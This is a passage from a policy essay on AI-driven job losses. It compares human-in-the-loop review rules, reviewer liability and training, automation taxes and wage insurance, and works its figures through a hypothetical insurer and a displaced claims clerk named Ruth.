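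One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the level of cooling water, and the operators relied on another gauge that was misleading. Managers had also ignored problems with the plant's filters for weeks.

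In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat at the wheel. Prosecutors charged the driver but not Uber, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had been looking at her phone, but federal investigators also criticised Uber's safety procedures. Her job was to watch a car that usually drove itself and react within seconds when it failed, which is hard to do for hours on end.

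Someone who supervises driverless lorries remotely could have even less control. Suppose one person watches fifty lorries and each needs two minutes of help every two hours. Helping them would take 50 minutes of every hour, and if two lorries needed help at once, one would have to wait. If the waiting lorry then crashed, the company could say a human supervisor was responsible for it.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes a similar pattern in AI, where companies that provide a system disclaim responsibility for harm, and having a human in the loop shifts liability to users and contractors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that under European data protection law, the organisation remains accountable even if a reviewer approved the decision. In its example, the reviewer handles 300 proposals a day, about one every 96 seconds. But no court has yet divided responsibility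 between an organisation that uses an AI agent and the person who reviews the agent's actions.

California's AB 2575, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have made it harder for defendants to escape liability by blaming a clinician who hadn't overridden bad advice from software. Such a rule would leave more of the cost of mistakes with the organisations that choose the system and set the pace of work. The large insurer with 100,000 denials a year would save about $860,000 in pay by allowing one minute for each review instead of fifteen. It would have a financial reason to allow fifteen minutes only if it expected hurried reviews to cost it more than that in compensation and penalties.

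Complete immunity would give reviewers less reason to check anything. A better rule would judge them by what a competent person could have done with the same time and information. Protection from lawsuits still wouldn't stop an employer from dismissing a reviewer for being slow. Preventing that would take a separate ban on retaliation, which AB 2575 also included.

### Where will the next reviewers come from?

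If software decides claims, new reviewers won't get the years of practice that Ruth had. Employers may not notice their inexperience at first, because AI lets novices produce expert-level work, as Rousse and Scapini note in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI* (2026).

Translators used to learn on simple, general texts, which AI now often handles. Bowker and Rodrigues found that, of 48 Quebec translators who could supervise student placements, 23 were less willing or no longer willing to do so because of AI, while 7 were more willing. Girletti and Lefer report that, in the European survey, the share of freelancers with less than two years' experience who saw translation as a viable long-term career fell from 69% in 2024 to 41% in 2025.

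Training reviewers would not have to cost much. Suppose the large insurer replaces 147 clerks with 15 reviewers who each stay for thirty years. It would need one new reviewer every two years. It could pay each trainee Ruth's old salary of $62,400 a year to decide claims by hand for two years, even though software could decide them faster. With one trainee at a time, that would cost less than 1% of the $8.2 million a year the insurer saves in clerks' pay.

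But an insurer might still be reluctant to train reviewers in case a competitor hires them away. A law could require reviewers to have a minimum amount of experience making decisions unaided, so that insurers would have to provide it or pay more for people who have it. Governments could also share the cost of training. Bowker and Rodrigues point to a Canadian programme that pays up to half the cost of short placements for young people in companies, and up to 70% in non-profit organisations. American railroads took a different approach and turned firemen's jobs into training posts for engineers.

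Universities can provide some practice through simulated translation agencies, in which students run projects and correct machine output. These simulations take a lot of teaching time and can't easily reproduce years of unusual cases.

### When review work is good work

Checking a machine's output can leave people with the better parts of a job. The Financial Times reports that experienced software developers now spend less time typing code and more time planning, coordinating and using judgement. Translators, by contrast, have lost the creative part of their work and kept the routine checking. DevelopmentAid's *Artificial intelligence and labour markets* describes a report by the European Training Foundation, an EU agency, that finds a similar divide across occupations. Highly educated people with digital skills tend to benefit most, while others face more intense work, less discretion and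 closer surveillance.

Post-editing can also pay well. Swiss freelancers who worked directly for clients charged an average of 94 Swiss francs an hour for it, slightly more than the 90 francs they charged for revising, though only 25 people gave a figure for post-editing. The way translators charge matters as much as the amount. A freelancer who charges by the hour is paid for the extra time it takes to fix a poor machine translation, while one paid by the word through an agency is not. ITI (2026) reports that translators were more satisfied when they had steady work and fair, transparent arrangements with project managers.

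Union contracts can secure similar terms for people who couldn't negotiate them alone. Under the 2023 Hollywood writers' contract, a studio couldn't have AI write the first draft and then pay a writer only the lower fee for a rewrite, because AI-written text didn't count as a writer's work. Freelance translators have no equivalent contract with most agencies.

A licence is more useful if it comes with the authority to refuse. SB 1011, a 2026 California bill on critical infrastructure, proposed to give workers "unimpeded authority" to override an AI model, according to Khan. An earlier version would also have banned performance targets that might pressure workers into accepting the model's recommendations. That ban would address the pressure Day described more directly, because a right to disagree is little use to a worker who misses her targets whenever she uses it.

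A limit on caseload would help even reviewers who rarely disagree. If the large insurer had to limit each reviewer to 40 denials a day, the reviewer would have 12 minutes for each. The insurer would then need about twelve reviewers, instead of one approving every denial at a minute each. It would have to pay for the extra staff, and might respond by having software approve more of the doubtful claims so that fewer needed review.

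## Should governments slow the loss of jobs or insure against it?

Governments should probably rely more on insurance than on slowing job losses. Economists have made a serious argument for slowing automation, but it supports a small, temporary tax much better than a permanent rule that a person must do the work.

Brookings wants governments to use four kinds of response to AI. Brakes, such as human-in-the-loop rules, delay job losses. Buffers, such as wage insurance, soften the losses. Steers encourage workers to train for occupations safer from AI and employers to use AI in ways that make workers more valuable. Shifts are larger changes, such as a shorter working week or a public fund that owns shares in AI companies.

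Delaying layoffs helps workers only if they can use the extra time. If a rule delayed the layoffs at the insurer where Ruth works by five years, she could save money or take a course while she was still earning. If she did neither, she would be looking for work at 57 instead of 52.

### Why automation might come too fast

Economists usually defend a tax on automation as a way to share its gains more fairly, with some loss of output. Beraja and Zorzi (2024) argue in *Inefficient Automation* that slowing automation can be worthwhile even for a government that doesn't care about inequality.

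Their argument starts with workers whose pay falls because a machine can do their job. These workers can move to another occupation, but openings come slowly, some people spend months unemployed or retraining, and some of their old skills are useless in the new job. Their income is therefore lowest in the first years and then partly recovers. People who expect to earn more later would normally borrow to get through the bad years, but few banks will lend against future wages.

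The firm uses the market interest rate to weigh the cost of the machine against the money it would save later. That rate reflects how people with savings value money now compared with money later. At 5%, an investor would give up $1,000 today for about $1,280 in five years. Ruth, who is behind on her rent, might give up $1,500 in five years for $1,000 today.

Slowing automation allows a trade between Ruth and investors, because it keeps her wage up now in return for lower output later. Both would be better off if, for example, a delay moved $1,000 from investors to Ruth today and $1,400 from Ruth to investors in five years. The firm has no reason to consider this benefit, so it automates too soon.

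The argument is weaker for workers who have savings or can borrow. Beraja and Zorzi note that language AI tends to affect better-paid people, who can borrow more easily than cashiers or factory workers. The argument fails if pay never recovers, because workers then have no higher future income to borrow against. Workers just too young to qualify for RTAA, the US wage insurance programme, regained about half their lost pay within four years, which fits the argument fairly well.

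Beraja and Zorzi fitted their model to the decline of routine work in the United States since 1980. The best tax on investment in automation started at about 5%, rose to 6.5% over a decade, then fell to roughly zero by year 25. With the tax, automation took 22 years instead of 16 to get halfway to its final level.

Workers in the automated occupations gained the equivalent of a 0.8% rise in consumption. Other workers lost the equivalent of 0.19% and later generations 0.08%, for an overall gain of 0.2%. In a 2022 draft, Beraja and Zorzi had put the overall gain at 4%, so the estimate seems to depend heavily on how they set up the model.

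### How large should a tax be?

Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro (2017), in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, make a different argument for a similar answer. In their model, the government can see what people earn but not what kind of worker they are. If it gives generous support to people on a routine worker's income, some better-paid people will work fewer hours to collect it. A tax on robots narrows the pay gap between routine and better-paid workers, which makes cutting hours less tempting and lets the government give routine workers more.

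The tax makes sense only while the labour force includes people who chose routine work before robots became cheap. Later generations can choose other occupations, and helping them stay in routine work would discourage that choice. In a 2020 revision, the best tax was 5.1% in the first decade, 2.2% in the second, 0.6% in the third and zero after that.

*Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (Costinot and Werning, 2022) relies less on a particular model of the workplace and more on estimates of how robots had changed wages at different income levels. Its published range for a robot tax is 1% to 3.7% of the robot's value, according to the MIT news article *Should we tax robots?* (Dizikes, 2022). Costinot and Werning also show that the best tax can fall as robots spread, even if inequality is rising, because each additional robot may affect wages less.

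One recent argument implies a much larger tax. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) points out that displaced workers are also customers. Suppose replacing a $60,000 worker with AI saves a firm $42,000 but costs its industry $21,000 in sales, because she has less to spend. If ten equal firms share the industry, the firm that replaced her loses only $2,100 of those sales. Each firm therefore automates more than would be best for all ten. Correcting this would take a tax of $18,900 for each worker replaced, equal to the sales lost by the other nine firms.

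That figure assumes she replaces only 30% of her lost income and workers spend half their income on the industry's products. If she instead found a $45,000 job, the lost sales would be $7,500, and wage insurance covering half her pay cut would reduce them to $3,750. The basic model also counts only profits and wages, which leaves out a benefit to customers. Firms in the model produce as much as before, so weaker demand lowers prices.

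### Why a tax fits better than a permanent rule

A tax on automation mostly discourages automation that saves little more than it costs. Suppose software costs an insurer $2 million a year and saves $7.9 million in pay. A 5% tax adds $100,000 to the cost, and the insurer buys the software anyway. A smaller insurer that would pay the same price but save only $2.05 million puts off the purchase. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo favour an automation tax because the automation it prevents adds little to productivity but still displaces workers. A rule reserving claims decisions for people would prevent both insurers from automating them, however much they could save.

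This also means a small tax might not have saved Ruth's job, though it would slow automation across the economy and raise money that could help pay for wage insurance.

In these models, the case for slowing automation ends once the affected workers have moved to other work or retired. A permanent rule would stay in force after that, as the agreements that kept firemen on diesel locomotives did. A temporary rule would fit better, such as one that let an insurer cut no more than a quarter of its claims staff in any year and expired after four years. But it would delay very useful automation as much as barely profitable automation.

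Existing human-in-the-loop rules also cover the wrong people for this purpose. The economic case for slowing job loss is strongest for workers who have few savings and would take a long time to find another job, but the rules are more likely to protect a therapist than a claims clerk.

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites sceptics who think automation taxes are hard to define, administer and justify. A tax office can count self-checkouts, but a tax on language models that replace workers would be harder to define, because the same model may replace one clerk and help another. Beraja and Zorzi suggest that governments could temporarily reduce tax breaks for automation, as South Korea has done, or require firms to pay severance when they automate. Reducing tax breaks seems a sensible first step, because US tax law already appears to favour automation.

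### What slowing automation costs

If a rule kept 132 clerks doing work that software could do, and each could produce $45,000 a year doing other work, the country would lose about $5.9 million of output a year. Their employer would pass at least some of the cost of their wages on to policyholders, many of whom earn less than the clerks.

Human-in-the-loop rules can also make services worse. If Sweden had required two radiologists to read every mammogram, hospitals there couldn't have adopted the AI-supported method that found a higher share of cancers in a large trial.

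Rules also tend to protect people who are already organised or licensed. Brookings reports that just under 6% of American private-sector workers belong to a union, and that the workers most exposed to AI are the least likely to be members. It also warns that relatively few people have ever made the high-stakes decisions that most of the new laws cover, such as decisions about parole or child welfare.

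Reserving more tasks for licensed workers can make it harder for displaced people to find new jobs. Brookings' *Ways to help workers suffering from AI-related job losses* recommends loosening licensing requirements to make it easier for these workers to change occupation. Ruth would gain more from a faster way to qualify for a licensed job at the clinic than from a law that protects the people who already have one.

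### Do safety nets fail too?

If slowing automation makes the country poorer, governments could let it proceed and compensate the people who lose from it. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) shows in a theoretical model that a tax on workers who gain from AI can keep the losers' wages at their old level and still leave the winners better off, because total output has grown. A real government would have to work out who gains and who loses.

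Gramm and Solon (2026), in *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition*, doubt that government support would work. Gramm once chaired the Senate Banking Committee, and Solon is a fellow at the Hudson Institute, a think tank. They argue that Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) didn't raise earnings and that people outside the programme found work faster. They also cite research in which each extra week of unemployment benefits kept people out of work for up to one more day. Their largest claim is that as welfare spending grew, the share of able-bodied people in the poorest fifth who were working or looking for work fell from 68% in 1967 to 36%.

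The evidence on TAA is more favourable than they suggest. Participants took longer to find work partly because they were training, and the training seems to have raised their earnings in the long run. Equitable Growth attributes much of the programme's failure to its limited reach, which is a reason to simplify access.

The effect of extending unemployment benefits also looks less alarming when added up. Thirteen extra weeks would keep someone out of work for at most 13 more days, and some people would use that time to find a better job. The fall in work among the poorest fifth doesn't show that welfare reduced work, because people without work are more likely to be in the poorest fifth anyway.

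Gramm and Solon's worry about paying people not to work applies least to wage insurance, which pays only those who have found a job. They would instead have the government impose a work requirement and use AI to assess unemployed people, train them and match them with vacancies. They say no government has yet used AI this way for unemployed people or welfare recipients. Better matching could help people find jobs sooner, but Ruth would still earn $300 a week less at the clinic.

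Cost is a more serious objection. Beraja and Zorzi calculate that wage supplements would have to pay the average worker in an automated occupation $19,116 to match the benefit of their tax, or about $1.1 trillion in total. That total would be paid over decades and covers more than half the 1980 workforce, including many people who never lost a job. A programme only for displaced workers would cost far less, but it would not help people who keep their jobs and miss out on raises.

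### The two policies compared

| | Human-in-the-loop rule | Wage insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | People who do the protected work, including future hires | Displaced workers who find lower-paid jobs |
| Who pays | Employers, then customers through higher prices | Usually taxpayers |
| Speed | Can prevent a layoff if already in force | Pays only after the worker starts a new job |
| Visibility | Jobs are easy to see, costs are hard to see | Costs appear in the government's budget |
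| Exit | Usually lasts until lawmakers change it | Each worker's payments end after about two years |

Equitable Growth considers speed most important in helping people who lose their jobs to AI. A rule requiring human review can take more than a year to pass and come into force, and by then employers may be automating other work. A wage insurance programme for all displaced workers would cover those in newly affected occupations without a new law.

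Visibility affects how long each policy survives. Drivers in Oregon could see the attendant at the pump but not the few cents a gallon that the job added to the price. Wage insurance has a budget that Congress can cut, and its recipients look like any other employee. Congress ended new enrolment in TAA by not renewing the programme, whereas thousands of firemen's jobs survived for more than twenty years after arbitrators found them unnecessary.

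Even a tax meant to be temporary may last too long. Rebelo and colleagues point out that each later government would be tempted to keep taxing robots to help the routine workers of its own time. If young people expected that, fewer would learn other skills. An end date written into the law would help, though a later legislature could extend it.

### What each policy would buy at the insurer

Suppose the large insurer with 147 claims staff, each paid about $60,000, automates most of their work, but a rule requires a person to review every denial. If careful review takes 15 people, their pay comes to $900,000 a year. If the other 132 find jobs at $45,000, wage insurance with RTAA's $10,000 cap and no age limit would pay them at most $1.32 million in total.

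Over two years, those 132 people lose $3.96 million in pay, so wage insurance replaces a third of it. The insurer saves $7.9 million a year on their wages, before the cost of the software, and two months of that saving would pay for all the wage insurance.

The $900,000 gives 15 people jobs that pay $15,000 a year more than they could earn elsewhere, a gain to them of $225,000 a year. Better decisions have to justify the rest. If the reviewers correctly overturn 1 in 100 of the 100,000 proposed denials, each correction costs $900, which is good value if a typical refused claim is worth several thousand dollars. If the software improves and they need to overturn only 1 in 1,000, each correction costs $9,000, and customers would probably be better off with a simple appeal.

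The review rule is a poor use of money if the goal is to help the clerks. Paying all 147 of them $10,000 each would cost $1.47 million once, less than the reviewers earn in two years. But wage insurance doesn't help a customer whose claim the software wrongly denies, so the insurer may need wage insurance for the clerks and the review rule for its customers.

Slowing job loss and insuring against it can also support each other. *Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) finds that temporary taxes on new technology can still help when the government already has income taxes and assistance programmes. Slower layoffs also mean that fewer displaced workers compete for the same vacancies at once, which should reduce crowding out.

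Suppose a temporary rule makes the insurer spread its 132 job cuts evenly over four years, starting with 33 immediately. Together, the clerks would work 198 more years, at a cost to the insurer of $11.9 million. If they could all have found $45,000 jobs straight away, the delay would raise their pay by only $3 million, so the insurer would spend about $4 for each extra dollar they received. If none of them could have found work, they would gain nearly the whole $11.9 million, losing only their unemployment benefits.

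Delaying layoffs is most useful when jobs are scarce, while wage insurance works best when laid-off workers can find new jobs. A government could keep wage insurance running permanently and limit the pace of layoffs only while unemployment was high. The limit would need an exemption for employers that couldn't afford to keep paying their workers, or it might bankrupt some of them and put all their employees out of work.
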